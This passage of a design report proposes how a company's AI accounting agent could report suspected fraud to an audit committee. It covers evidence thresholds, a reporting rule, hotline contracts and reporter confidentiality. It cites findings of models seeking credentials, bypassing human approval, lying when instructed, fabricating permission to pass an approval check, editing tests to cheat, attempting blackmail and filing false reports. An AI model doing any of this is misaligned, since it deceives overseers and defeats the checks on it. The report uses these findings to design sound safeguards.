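That limit needs to be explicit, because models don't reliably stop when they lack access. Anthropic tested its models on computer tasks that began at a login screen for which they had no password, and all its production models tried to obtain credentials in every task. It also found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that require human approval. An instruction to "investigate further" could therefore lead an agent to search the finance chief's private folders, and people would then dispute how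 it had obtained anything it found there.

The agent's inquiry should also have a time limit. Harrow pays for the agent to reconcile receivables, and an open-ended inquiry would slow that work, possibly enough for the user to notice. A limit of half an hour is arbitrary but ample for a system that can read hundreds of documents in that time. The committee's investigators have the proper authority and can do the rest.

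### How much evidence is enough

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a threshold, though it was written for people. It protects an employee of a listed company who reports conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be securities fraud, certain other federal frauds or a breach of SEC rules. The belief can be mistaken, but the employee must actually hold it, and a reasonable person with the same training and knowledge of the facts must be able to hold it too.

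The second standard governs lawyers who represent a company before the SEC. A 2003 SEC rule requires them to report "credible evidence" of a material violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together. The rule defines this awkwardly, as evidence from which a prudent and competent lawyer would be unreasonable not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The SEC explained that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but can mean less than an even chance. A lawyer who gets no appropriate response must go to the audit committee or another independent part of the board, and may go there directly if reporting to the two officers would be futile.

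| | Employee's reasonable belief | Lawyer's credible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the standard does | Protects a person who has reported | Obliges a person to report |
| State of mind | The employee must actually believe it | No actual belief needed |
| Whose judgment sets the measure | A reasonable person with the employee's training and knowledge | A prudent and competent lawyer |
| Seriousness | No separate test of materiality | The violation must be material |
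| Difficulty for an AI system | Nobody can say what it "actually believes" | It may lack context a lawyer would have |

The lawyer's standard suits Harrow's agent better. A low threshold encourages employees who fear for their jobs to report, but for an agent it would mostly add unhelpful reports. The lawyer's standard also depends on the evidence rather than anyone's state of mind, and it allows reports to the audit committee when the usual recipients are the problem. Harrow can replace the prudent lawyer with a prudent accountant who has seen the same records as the agent.

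The main argument against this choice is that the agent may lack context. An accountant at Harrow might know that the outside auditor had approved the side letters over lunch, while the agent would see only the letters and entries. The agent should therefore list the innocent explanations it could not rule out, but it should not have to rule them all out before filing. If it did, it would stay silent whenever someone had kept the relevant records from it.

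*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser test and argues that AI reporting should follow formal rules and avoid "random snitching". The test accepts a report if the agent had authorised access to the information, its message alleges non-trivial wrongdoing by the organisation that built or deployed the agent, and the claim is coherent and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it. Many suspicions would pass. For example, a claim that someone had stolen the entire inventory might pass until a reliable stock count contradicted it. The consistency check is a good minimum, but Harrow needs the likelihood test as well.

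Slavkovik and colleagues also order the recipients, from internal compliance to an independent auditor and then a regulator. An agent may skip the compliance department in urgent cases. For Harrow, the exception should depend on whom the department answers to rather than on urgency. If it answers to the finance chief, the report should bypass it, even though the side letters might wait a week without harm.

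### What the user hears and whether the work goes on

Most findings, such as a customer paying an invoice twice, should still go to the user. The exception is when the records connect the problem to the user or to anyone the user reports to. At Harrow, the whole finance department works for the chief financial officer, so the agent would tell nobody in it about the side letters.

Recent tests give some reason to worry that an agent told to keep quiet about a report may lie about it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when its instructions asked for them and the harm seemed low. A general instruction to "avoid alerting the user" might therefore lead an agent to falsely assure the user that the accounts are clean. It is safer for the agent to tell anyone who asks whether it has filed a report that it does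 not discuss reports, whether or not it has filed one.

The user may also try to explain the matter away. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. If the finance chief says the auditor approved some unusual year-end terms, the agent should record the remark and look for the approval, but it should not drop the report because of the remark.

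*AIs as Whistleblowers* has the assistant finish a legitimate task, and leaves open whether it should ever carry out a harmful instruction and report it afterwards. In accounting, the two are fairly easy to tell apart. Matching payments to invoices does no harm, so the agent can continue. Posting an entry that puts the disputed sales into the quarter's revenue, or certifying that the receivables are in order, would make the agent part of the misstatement. It should leave those items open under the ordinary "not reconciled" status it uses for dozens of others. If someone tells it to delete a side letter, it should refuse, even though refusing may alert that person to its suspicions.

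### Public hotlines for AI agents

AI agents that have no reporting channel may improvise one. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published two emails he had received, one from a self-described AI agent. He suspected that models had learned from their training data to write to him about security problems. An agent that chooses a recipient this way is relying on fame, which doesn't make someone the right person to learn about a company's accounts.

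Two hotlines for AI agents opened in September 2026. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) says they were set up after a series of incidents so that agents could report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built one for agents that can use the internet only to fetch web pages. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) explains that the agent writes its message into the web address it requests, so the request delivers the report. The other hotline, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. It supplies a one-line command that an agent can run without a browser or an email account. It also accepts reports from people, and the sender can mark a report for public display.

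Both designs solve an access problem, and a company could copy them. An agent that can only read web pages could reach Harrow's own channel the same way. Web addresses often end up in server logs, however, so the message should contain a case number instead of the allegation.

The public hotlines would be a poor place to send Harrow's findings. Their operators cannot open Harrow's ledger, question its auditor or order anyone to preserve documents. The report would also leave the company before anyone there had checked it. A company channel, by contrast, lets the company ignore the reports it receives. The hotlines are better suited to their stated purpose, reporting misbehaviour by AI agents, where the evidence may be technical and the company may not know that anything has happened.

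Petraeus, whose company Ethena sells hotline software, argues that an internal channel makes agents less likely to report externally, provided they learn of it before deployment. She has a commercial interest in that view, but the results of Guey and colleagues make it plausible that instructing an agent will change its behavior. Her practical advice is sound in any case. Some agents can fill in a web form while others need email or a direct software connection, so a company should test which works.

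### Harrow's rule and the agent's first report

The following rule is a design proposal. The audit committee should control its wording, and nobody in finance should be able to edit it. Otherwise, the finance chief could remove the rule by changing the agent's settings.

1. File a report when records you have read for your task make it reasonably likely that someone has materially misstated the accounts or overridden a control, or has committed bribery, hidden a product danger or misused personal data. Put routine mismatches on the ordinary exceptions list.
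2. Do not go looking for misconduct that your task gives you no reason to suspect.
3. Before filing, spend up to 30 minutes looking for an innocent explanation in records your task already opens. Do not question people, seek new access, try passwords or get around a block.
4. If time runs out, or looking further would alert someone involved, file what you have and list what you could not check.
5. Tell the user what you found, unless the records connect the matter with the user or with anyone to whom the user reports.
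6. Never say anything false to protect a report. If anyone asks whether you have filed one, reply that you do not discuss reports.
7. Continue the task, but do not post, approve or certify the affected items. Refuse to alter or destroy records about them.
8. Send the report only to the committee's channel. If the channel fails, use the backup address at the committee's outside lawyers. Nothing here limits what any person may tell the SEC.

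*AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether an AI system should contact outsiders when the internal channel has failed. Clause 8 prohibits such contact, and a second address that management does not control covers the most likely failures. If both addresses fail, the system reports nothing outside the company, which is a real drawback of the rule.

The report must separate what the records contain from what the agent concludes from them. Models sometimes invent the evidence they cite. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where the model got past an approval check by quoting permission that the user had never written. Such workarounds were rare, at under 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but one invented quotation in a report about a finance chief could discredit everything else in it. Each fact should therefore link to the original record, so that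 a reader can check it without trusting the agent.

The report should also leave out any percentage for the likelihood of wrongdoing. Until Harrow has compared the agent's past reports with what investigators found, a figure such as 80% would look like a measurement when it is only a guess. Applied to the side letters, with some invented details added, the rule would produce a report like this:

| Part of the report | What the agent writes |
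|---|---|
| Subject | Possible overstatement of fourth-quarter revenue. The records mention the chief financial officer. |
| Facts, each with a link to the record | Nine invoices from the last four days of the quarter total $38 million, and the ledger counts all of them as revenue. A signed side letter for each sale lets the customer return the goods. A note on each entry reads "book now per CFO". The accounts open to me contain no reserve for these returns. |
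| Inference | Some or all of the $38 million may not belong in the quarter. This depends on the return terms and on how many returns Harrow should have expected. |
| What the facts do not establish | That the chief financial officer wrote or approved the notes, knew of the letters, or meant to mislead anyone. |
| Innocent explanations still open | A reserve may exist in an account I cannot read. The outside auditor may have seen the letters and agreed with the treatment. The customers may have given up the right to return the goods. |
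| What I checked | Contracts, shipping records, payments and the auditor correspondence open to this task, for 22 minutes. I asked nobody and changed nothing. |
| State of the task | The nine invoices remain "not reconciled". I have not told the user about this report. |
| What may be urgent | Preserving the letters and the entry notes, and resolving the question before Harrow publishes its results. |

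## Using an outside hotline provider to receive the reports

Harrow's agent may send its reports only to the audit committee's channel, and the committee wants an outside hotline provider to receive them. Providers built this service for people who phone or fill in a form. Few companies outsource the whole job. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* reports a winter 2022–23 survey of members of the ACFE and The IIA, the professional bodies for fraud examiners and internal auditors. Among respondents whose employer had a hotline programme, 11% said an outside company ran all of it, 43% said outsiders and staff shared the work, and 41% said staff did everything.

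### How a report travels

EthicsPoint, a typical outside system from the hotline vendor NAVEX, lets a person fill in a web form or telephone an interviewer. According to NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*, the interviewer asks for the same information as the form and types the answers into it, so both routes produce the same written report. The script in NAVEX's *How to File a Report* (2016) has the reporter pick a category, decide whether to give their name, and then say who was involved (with job titles), what happened, where, when and for how long.

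The system then issues a random number, the Report Key, and the reporter chooses a password. An anonymous reporter can use these to return by web or telephone, add details and answer the company's questions without being identified. How soon reporters should check back varies by client. EthicsPoint's *Report by Phone* asks them to return in two to three business days, and EthicsPoint's *What to Expect During the Investigation Process* tells them to look within seven to ten. A reporter who loses the key or password has to file a new report and mention the old one.

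NAVEX stores the report on its server, and a routing table determines who at the client can open it, based on the type of violation and the location. A theft from a warehouse might go to a regional security manager, and an accounting concern to the audit committee. According to NAVEX's product page, delivery typically takes under a minute.

The last safeguard ensures that people named in a report receive neither notice of it nor access to it. Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) describes how this works at a university client. If the reporter lists a member of the review team as involved or as a manager, the system blocks that person and another investigator takes the case.

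This safeguard depends on how the reporter fills in the form. Georgia Tech ties it to two sections of the form, so a name that appears only in the narrative might not trigger it. If Harrow's agent quoted the note "book now per CFO" in its narrative and left the name field empty, the software could deliver the report to the chief financial officer. Georgia Tech's description also doesn't say that the block extends to the named person's staff, so the controller might still receive the report even if the agent filled in the field correctly.

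### What the provider's independence covers

An outside provider, not the company's managers, makes the first record of each report. It saves the original wording with a date and a number before anyone at the company opens the report, so managers can't lose it on the way to the audit committee or hold it back until after the company's results come out. Managers may still be able to edit or delete the report later, depending on the administrator rights in the software, so the contract has to settle those rights.

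An outside provider has only limited independence from management. Management may choose the vendor, pay it, decide who receives the reports and hold the administrator's password. Management usually also investigates the complaints. At Con Edison, a listed utility, EthicsPoint tells people who file reports that the company's own investigation group will review the concern and reply within four to five business days. ACFE and The IIA also asked who oversees the programme inside the organisation. Respondents could name several parties, and 42% named internal audit, 36% the audit committee, 36% the compliance department and 14% the chief executive.

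A Canadian fraud examiner told ACFE and The IIA that at many companies, a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive judges the merit of each complaint and may dismiss one without the board knowing about it. An outside provider would have a copy of that complaint, but the copy would help only if the directors could see it.

Payment is a subtler weakness. A vendor that treats the finance chief as its customer can fail the audit committee without tampering with a report, by agreeing when the chief asks it to change who receives the reports.

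### The alternatives

A company does not have to use an outside provider. Transparency International's *Key elements of an effective whistleblowing mechanism* lists line managers, a designated person or committee, an outsourced service, and combinations of these as possible recipients of reports. Four alternatives to a provider are realistic when the report is about a senior officer.

The simplest way to receive reports is a mailbox that the audit committee's chair reads. It costs almost nothing and has no middleman. But if the mailbox is on the company's mail server, the server's administrators may be able to open it, and at some companies they work for the finance chief. This arrangement also depends on how one busy director reacts to an unsigned message. UNH's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment by James Hunton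 and Jacob Rose with 83 participants. Journal of Accountancy's *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (2014) reports that in such research, audit committee members found anonymous reports less credible than signed ones and were less willing to spend resources on them. A study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies had similar results.

Directors may well discount a report from software in the same way. Being able to ask questions seems to help. *Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era* (Rahmatdi, 2023) cites research in which anonymous reports were as credible as signed ones if the two sides could exchange messages. A hotline provider's system allows this, unlike a plain mailbox.

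Internal audit is probably more useful for checking reports than for receiving them. It knows the ledger and could probably check Harrow's side letters within a day. But it is suited to receiving reports only if its head answers to the committee, and WorldCom's did not. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, also found that the quality of the internal audit department generally did not affect whether people would report through channels that required their name.

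An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do about them, which is valuable for a frightened employee. But an AI system's report mainly needs a formal record, and ombuds offices traditionally keep few records and avoid formally receiving reports for the company.

An outside law firm has the strongest claim to confidentiality, through attorney-client privilege, provided it represents the committee. At Enron, management chose the company's regular law firm to review Sherron Watkins's warnings about its accounting, and the firm concluded that no wider investigation was needed. Lawyers are also expensive if the agent files many reports, as it may. Harrow's committee does better to keep its lawyers as the backup address and add them as a second recipient for reports about senior officers.

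### Do people prefer an outside hotline?

*An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009) found in two experiments that people were more willing to report fraud through an in-house hotline than through one run by an outsider, though many companies assume that employees trust an outsider more. The first experiment compared an anonymous hotline that had strong safeguards, including an outside administrator, with one that had weaker safeguards and was run in-house. The researchers did not expect people to prefer the weaker one, so they ran a second experiment that kept the other safeguards the same and varied only who ran the hotline.

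Janet Samuels, one of the experimenters, later co-wrote the Journal of Accountancy article, which explains that people would rather report to their own organisation and see a vendor's hotline as going outside it. The article puts the sample at more than 90 managers. Rahmatdi describes the participants as MBA students and the in-house line as run by human resources. The participants could have been both managers and MBA students, since many MBA students have management jobs.

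By Rahmatdi's account, however, a later study, *Under which conditions are whistleblowing "best practices" best?* (Zhang, Pany and Reckers, 2013), found that an outside hotline encouraged more reporting. Rahmatdi also cites evidence that lower-level employees prefer an outside line because it lowers the risk of retaliation. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, 54% of respondents with a fully outsourced programme called it very or extremely effective, against 47% for shared programmes and 39% for in-house ones. Many respondents help run the programmes they rated, though, and companies that pay for a provider may also take whistleblowing more seriously in general.

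The experiments measured what people said they would do about an invented fraud, and their results conflict, so they give Harrow little reason to choose either way. The better argument for a provider is that it creates an independent first record of each report. Harrow can reduce the drawback that Kaplan and colleagues found by following the Journal of Accountancy's advice to present the line as part of the company and as its preferred way to report.

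An AI agent has no colleagues to feel loyal to, so none of this applies to it directly. There may be a distant parallel, since a model trained to avoid leaks could treat a report to an outside address as one. Harrow should therefore state in the tool's description that the audit committee authorised the channel and that the provider works for the committee.

### A submission tool for the agent

It is unclear whether any hotline provider accepted reports from AI agents in late 2026. Ethena, the vendor that Petraeus co-founded, was testing whether agents could use its web form. It was also looking at the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside software, for agents that cannot use a browser. It had not announced a finished service. Other vendors may be further along, so Harrow should ask each bidder for a demonstration with its own agent.

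The most useful evidence on design comes from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez gave eight AI models nine programming problems whose test software was faulty, for example because it rejected valid answers. A model could cheat by writing in the expected answers or editing the tests. In some sessions it had a tool for reporting the problem to a human reviewer, a written policy against cheating, or both. Each combination ran 360 times.

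| What the models had | Sessions with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Models filed reports in 16.4% of sessions when they had only the tool and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. The instructions differed slightly between the two, which may explain part of the gap. In an earlier test by Gomez, where ten models had an opportunity to commit blackmail, an escalation channel cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. For Harrow, this supports installing the tool together with the committee's written rule.

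In the programming study, 153 of the 154 reports named the real fault. Every problem in those sessions had a fault to find, so the result can't be used to estimate how often an agent would report a ledger with nothing wrong in it. It also can't be used to judge how accurate accusations against people would be, because none of the reports made one.

Gomez's tool has four required fields: a category from a fixed list, an assessment of the problem, the approaches the agent tried, and a recommendation to the reviewer. The tool returns an error if the category is not on the list. Harrow's version needs more fields, because the software should be able to act on some of them before anyone reads the report.

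| Field | What the agent enters | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One category, such as revenue | Rejects anything not on the list |
| People | Name and title of everyone the records connect with the matter | Removes them, and everyone who works for them, from the distribution |
| Facts | Separate statements, each with a record number | Rejects a statement that has no record |
| Evidence | A copy of each record cited | Stores it with the date and time |
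| Inference and open explanations | Free text | Passes it on unchanged |
| Checks made | Records read and time spent | Attaches the session log for comparison |

The software, not the agent, should add the agent's identity, the model version and the time. Gomez warns that agents can fabricate reports, and cites work in which misaligned agents filed false ones to get rid of competitors. The provider should accept a submission as AI-made only if it carries a digital credential that Harrow issued to an agent. Otherwise an employee with a grudge could pass off their own accusation as an agent's.

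After a valid report, Gomez's tool returns a fixed receipt confirming that the report is waiting for human review. The receipt doesn't indicate whether the report was any good, so the agent can't learn from it which accusations succeed. Harrow should copy this but leave the allegation out of the receipt. Gomez's receipt repeats the first 200 characters of each free-text field, which at Harrow would put part of the allegation into the session history. That history should be set to hide the whole exchange from finance staff, but a receipt without the allegation limits the damage if the setting fails.

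The other change concerns the suggestion in Gomez's receipt that the agent mention the problem in its submitted work. Agents with the tool did so more often. These comments raised the share of sessions in which the fault came to light by 9.9 percentage points with the tool and 2.4 points without it. Such a comment helps when the reader is a programmer with a broken test, but in a receivables file it would warn the finance chief.

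The agent should send copies of the documents it cites as well as links to them. For Harrow, that means nine invoices, nine side letters and nine entry notes. The provider does not need to hold all of these. Customer contracts contain prices and personal details, and each extra copy increases the risk of exposing them in a breach.

Harrow can keep the full records in storage that the committee's lawyers control and give the provider the report and a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing one word of a side letter changes the code, so anyone can later check whether the letter in the lawyers' storage is the one the agent read. The agent may attach only records it cites, and the provider should not receive bank details or whole customer files.

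An employee can log back in a week later with a key and a password to answer follow-up questions. An agent's session may last minutes, and the next one usually starts with no memory of it. If the audit committee chair asks a few days later whether the agent looked for a returns reserve, nobody will be there to answer.

The best substitute is a new session with the same model, which the provider's system starts when a question arrives. The session gets read-only access to the agent's instructions and to the records and log that Harrow already keeps with each report. Finance should have no control over where it runs. The committee should treat the answer with some care, because the new session relies on the first one's records, much as a colleague would rely on a witness's notes. The answer should distinguish what comes from the log from what the new session has inferred. If the answer is already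 in the log, a person can read it there instead.

An agent with no memory between sessions may also file a duplicate report when it reconciles the same accounts the next month and finds the same side letters. Letting the agent search earlier reports would solve this but would also expose those reports to anyone who could question the agent. It is safer for the provider to compare record numbers and add the second report to the first case.

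### The contract

At Harrow, the finance chief approves the hotline provider's budget and could weaken the channel by cancelling the contract or choosing a cheaper version without outside storage. Rule 10A-3 requires the company to pay for the committee's ordinary administrative expenses as well as its advisers. The committee therefore has good grounds to sign the hotline contract itself and send the bill to finance.

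The committee should require these terms, all of which are design proposals:

1. The audit committee selects the provider, signs the contract, and alone may renew, reduce or end it. Harrow pays a year in advance. If a payment is late, the provider tells the chair and keeps the line open for at least 90 days.
2. Only the chair and one other committee member, acting together, may change the routing table or grant administrator rights. The provider confirms each change with both of them by telephone.
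3. Nobody at Harrow can edit or delete an original report. Corrections and comments go in as separate dated entries.
4. A report about a senior officer goes to the chair and the committee's lawyers at the same moment. If it names the chair, another committee member receives it instead.
5. Every month the provider sends the committee a list of all cases, including closed ones, with the date, subject, recipient and current status of each.
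6. The provider may not use reports to train AI models or share them with subcontractors without the committee's consent. It tells the committee's lawyers about any subpoena before it responds, unless the law forbids that.
7. The provider discloses any other products or services it sells to Harrow's management.
8. When the contract ends, the committee receives the complete archive, and the provider deletes its own copy only on the committee's written instruction.

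The monthly list is the term most likely to prevent what the Canadian fraud examiner described. Directors need only notice that an accounting case closed in two days with no explanation, not read every complaint. Human Resources Director's *What makes people trust a whistleblowing process to speak up?* (2026) recommends a similar record of who received a concern, what they did and why they closed it.

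The contract needs a separate clause on price. Ethicontrol, another vendor, explains in its *Whistleblowing FAQ* that its fee depends mainly on the number of employees, because that drives the load on its staff and systems. But headcount doesn't predict how many reports software will file. The Journal of Accountancy cites research in which lines with names like "Hotline" drew about four calls a year per 1,000 employees and lines with names like "Help Line" drew about 23. At those rates, Harrow's 20,000 employees would make 80 or 460 calls a year, while one misconfigured agent that filed every hour would produce 8,760 reports. The provider should hold any surge in a queue and alert the committee, and never discard the excess.

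Harrow should pay the provider a flat annual fee, and the provider should send usage figures only to the committee. A fee per report could alert the finance chief, because the invoice goes to accounts payable. If an invoice in the week after year end included the line "AI submissions: 1", the finance department would learn that an AI had filed a report and could guess that it concerned the year-end accounts.

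## Protecting the identity of the reporter when the reporter is an AI system

Harrow's finance chief could learn where a report came from through a line on an invoice. The report also carries a time, a session number and quotations from the ledger, each of which may identify a person. Companies already have ways to protect a reporter's identity, but they developed them for people who fear losing their jobs.

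### Anonymity, confidentiality and pseudonymity

A report is anonymous if nobody who receives it knows who made it. It is confidential if the recipient knows, or could find out, but restricts who else may know. A pseudonymous report falls between the two because the recipient knows the reporter only by a label, such as a case number, and can exchange messages with whoever holds it. A hotline that issues a return password offers pseudonymity, although most companies call it anonymity.

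Anonymity is an employee's best protection against retaliation because it doesn't depend on the recipient's discretion, but it prevents investigators from interviewing the reporter about what a document means. Confidentiality allows that interview but fails if one recipient reveals who the reporter is. Pseudonymity allows investigators to send written questions, but the reporter has to come back to read them, and most don't. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations. The median share of anonymous reporters who returned at least once was 31% in 2025, up from 26% in 2024.

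At the median organisation in that data, 55% of reports were anonymous. The median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. NAVEX excludes cases closed for lack of information, which are probably more often anonymous, so the real gap may be wider.

Anonymity may not be the whole cause of the gap, since people with good evidence may be more willing to give their names. Web reports are anonymous more often than telephone reports (71% versus 50% at the median), yet organisations substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports. Accounting reports also differ from the rest, with only 29% made anonymously in 2025, down from 35% in 2022. This figure pools all reports, so it gives more weight to large companies, where anonymity is less common.

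Several publications in 2026 warned of a rise in anonymous reporting. Park (2026), in *The 2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report*, describes the largest one-year increase that the hotline provider Ethico has recorded. Ethico's presenters blamed layoffs, unstable regulation, the retreat from diversity programmes and job insecurity. Keating, in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, also cites fear of retaliation and employees' worry that AI will take their jobs.

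Fear is a plausible cause of the rise in anonymous reporting, but the size of the rise differs between providers. NAVEX's median anonymous share rose by one percentage point and has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022. Safecall (2026), another provider, reports an anonymous share of 56% of cases, a 9% increase since 2019. Some of the change may come from the move to web forms. NAVEX's median anonymous share did not change between 2024 and 2025 for either web or telephone reports, so a shift from telephone to web could raise the overall share even if reporters were no more afraid.

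The interviewer can also affect whether reporters identify themselves. Park reports that 53 to 55% of people who start a hotline contact anonymously give their name by the end of the call. That may help explain why Ethico can advertise in its *2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report* (2026) that 68% of reporters identify themselves, a far higher share than NAVEX finds.

### Whom Section 806 protects

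Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the source of the "reasonably believes" threshold, mainly protects against retaliation. A company may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass "an employee" because of a lawful act "done by the employee", according to the text on a federal whistleblower site, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Protected acts include giving information to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who wins a claim gets the job back with the same seniority, along with back pay with interest and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

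Congress wrote the section because employees are often "the only firsthand witnesses to the fraud", as the Supreme Court recounted in an opinion published by Justia. That reasoning fits Harrow's agent rather well, since the agent may be the only reader to have compared the side letters with the ledger. But the text does not fit the agent, because software has no terms of employment for a company to worsen and a court cannot award it back pay. The word "agent" appears in the section only in the list of those who must not retaliate, where it has the older legal sense of someone who acts for a company.

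Legal protection from retaliation is limited even for people. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) reports that about 150 countries have some legal protection, but that many people who expose corruption still suffer for it. Organisations in NAVEX's data substantiated 16% of retaliation complaints, compared with 46% of accounting complaints. I suspect a good part of the reason is that retaliation is hard to prove, though many of the complaints may also be mistaken. If so, a reporter is much safer if nobody identifies them in the first place.

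### The agent and its settings

Nobody can intimidate the agent, but the finance chief could stop it from reporting again. He could ask for new instructions, narrower access, a cheaper model or an end to the project, with a respectable business reason for each. The audit committee would lose a source and might no longer be able to rerun the same agent on the same records to check the first result.

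Harrow should not respond by making the agent hard to switch off. Staff must be able to stop a malfunctioning system at once, and if a pending report protected an agent from shutdown, a misaligned system would have an incentive to file one.

The committee needs a copy of the old version and a record of the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes records that let a company reconstruct who changed which configuration, on which model version and with which approvals. At Harrow, the technology department would save the existing version before any change, and the committee's lawyers would receive a list of changes every month. The list would go out whether or not an agent had filed anything, so sending it would not reveal a filing.

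### The employee whose session it was

Suppose Ellen, an analyst on Harrow's receivables team, starts the reconciliation on a January afternoon and goes home. The agent finds the side letters and files its report at 6:42 p.m. The report doesn't name Ellen, and she doesn't know it exists.

Ellen would still be easy to find. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) gives a sample log entry for an AI agent with a timestamp, a session number and the action taken, and recommends linking every action to the request that triggered it. This is good engineering, but it also lets anyone with the session number and access to the log find her request.

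The time is almost as identifying, because few people in finance will have had an agent running at 6:42. So are the quoted documents, because the contract archive records which account opened the nine side letters. If the agent works under Ellen's login, that account is hers. Even the agent's remark that "the accounts open to me" contain no reserve narrows the search to people with the same access.

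Removing the obvious fields may not be enough to protect the reporter's identity. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed in controlled experiments that some information about who was responsible for an agent's actions can be recovered without the usual logs. Harrow can make the reporter harder to identify by giving the agent its own login and by putting only the week, not the minute, on the copy that directors read. Every agent session could also end by sending the provider a message of the same size, empty unless there is a report, so that network records don't show which session sent one.

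Writing style can identify a human reporter, but it matters less when the reporter is an AI system. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that identifies, with high accuracy, who wrote a news article. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, found that having a language model rewrite blog posts and reviews lowered a standard score for identifying the writer by 60 to 70%. Harrow's agent writes in its own style, not Ellen's, but a reader who recognises machine prose will look first at the people who were using agents.

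Ellen may also have less legal protection than a colleague who called the hotline. Labor Department rules, quoted in the law firm Littler's review of the law as of early 2011, required that the employee had engaged in protected activity and that the employer "knew or suspected" it. The finance chief may well suspect Ellen, but she has done nothing that the law protects. She could argue that she caused information to reach the committee by starting the task, but the section also requires a reasonable belief that somebody broke the law, and Ellen had no belief about the side letters.

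European law leaves a similar gap. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), a court presumes that harm to a reporting person was retaliation, but that person must first establish that he or she made a report. The directive also covers a "facilitator", defined as a natural person who assists a reporting person, but Ellen would not qualify because she assisted nobody.

Harrow can close the gap with a policy that forbids retaliation against anyone a manager believes, rightly or wrongly, to be the source of a report. Someone has to monitor compliance, because Ellen can't object to treatment whose cause she doesn't know. Park recommends checking on reporters 30, 60 and 90 days after a case closes, but the checks on Ellen have to start on the first day and be done quietly. Human resources could send the committee's lawyers a monthly list of every dismissal, demotion and transfer in finance, and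 the lawyers could compare it with the names in their sealed files. If Ellen's name were on the list, they would tell her about the report promptly, since an employee has only 180 days to bring a claim under Section 806.

### Witnesses and the accused

A person who reports fraud usually decides whether to name the colleague who made the entries, whereas an agent copies the records with the names included. At Harrow, the clerk who typed "book now per CFO" on nine entries is an important witness, possibly a participant, and works in the CFO's department. The salespeople who signed the side letters and the customers' staff who countersigned them are in a similar position.

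The European Union requires reporting channels to keep confidential the identity of any third party a report mentions. Article 16 of its directive, in *Provisions Applicable to Internal and External Reporting*, also extends confidentiality to any information from which the reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced", which is a better test than a list of forbidden fields. Harrow could apply that test to both Ellen and the clerk, even where European law doesn't bind it. The agent would then write "the employee who posted the entries" in its narrative and put the name in the separate field that the provider's software uses to block recipients.

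The finance chief's identity also needs protection, because he may be innocent. KG Legal's *Whistleblower's personal data and Directive 2019/1937* quotes a requirement to protect, at all stages of the procedure, the identities of reporters, witnesses and the people a report concerns. A rumour that the auditors are looking at the finance chief could end his career and move the share price before anyone has checked whether a returns reserve exists.

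AI adds a danger for the finance chief, because an agent's errors spread when its output becomes another agent's input (*PROV-AGENT*, 2025). If Harrow's internal search could find the report, another agent preparing a briefing in June might retrieve it and describe him as a suspect, months after the committee had cleared him. Reports and drafts should therefore stay out of every index that other agents can search, and the committee should record the outcome on the first page of its file.

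### Should the AI itself be anonymous?

The anonymous route in Rule 10A-3 is for employees, so Harrow is free to decide whether its agent's reports arrive unsigned. There is a fair case for leaving them unsigned. Directors who know that software wrote a report may dismiss it or trust it too much, but if they don't know who wrote it, they might go straight to the invoices. Anonymity would also protect Ellen, because the committee could not leak her session number if it never received it.

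But investigators can't judge the report without knowing how it was produced. They need the model version, because some versions have known faults, and the instructions, because someone with a grudge may have told the agent to look for a problem with the finance chief. They also need the log to check whether the agent opened the accounts in which it says it found no reserve. Suppose three of Harrow's agents run on the same model and all misread the same clause in the side letters. Without identifying details, their reports would look like independent confirmation, but if the model versions were attached, the committee could see that all three might repeat the same mistake.

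Anonymity protects human reporters but makes it harder to follow up on their reports. An AI system has no job to lose, so anonymity would hinder the committee just as much and bring much less benefit. Confidentiality is the better choice, with the recipient holding a full record of which model, instructions, files and steps produced the report. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where compliance officers trace a disputed diagnosis back to the patient records an AI agent had opened and the conclusions it drew along the way. Harrow's investigators would trace the sentence about the missing reserve in the same way.

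Ellen can appear in that record under a pseudonym, such as "user A", while the committee's lawyers keep the key in a separate file. This protects her less than true anonymity would, since a court might order the lawyers to produce the key, but it lets investigators assess the agent's work without learning whose session it was.

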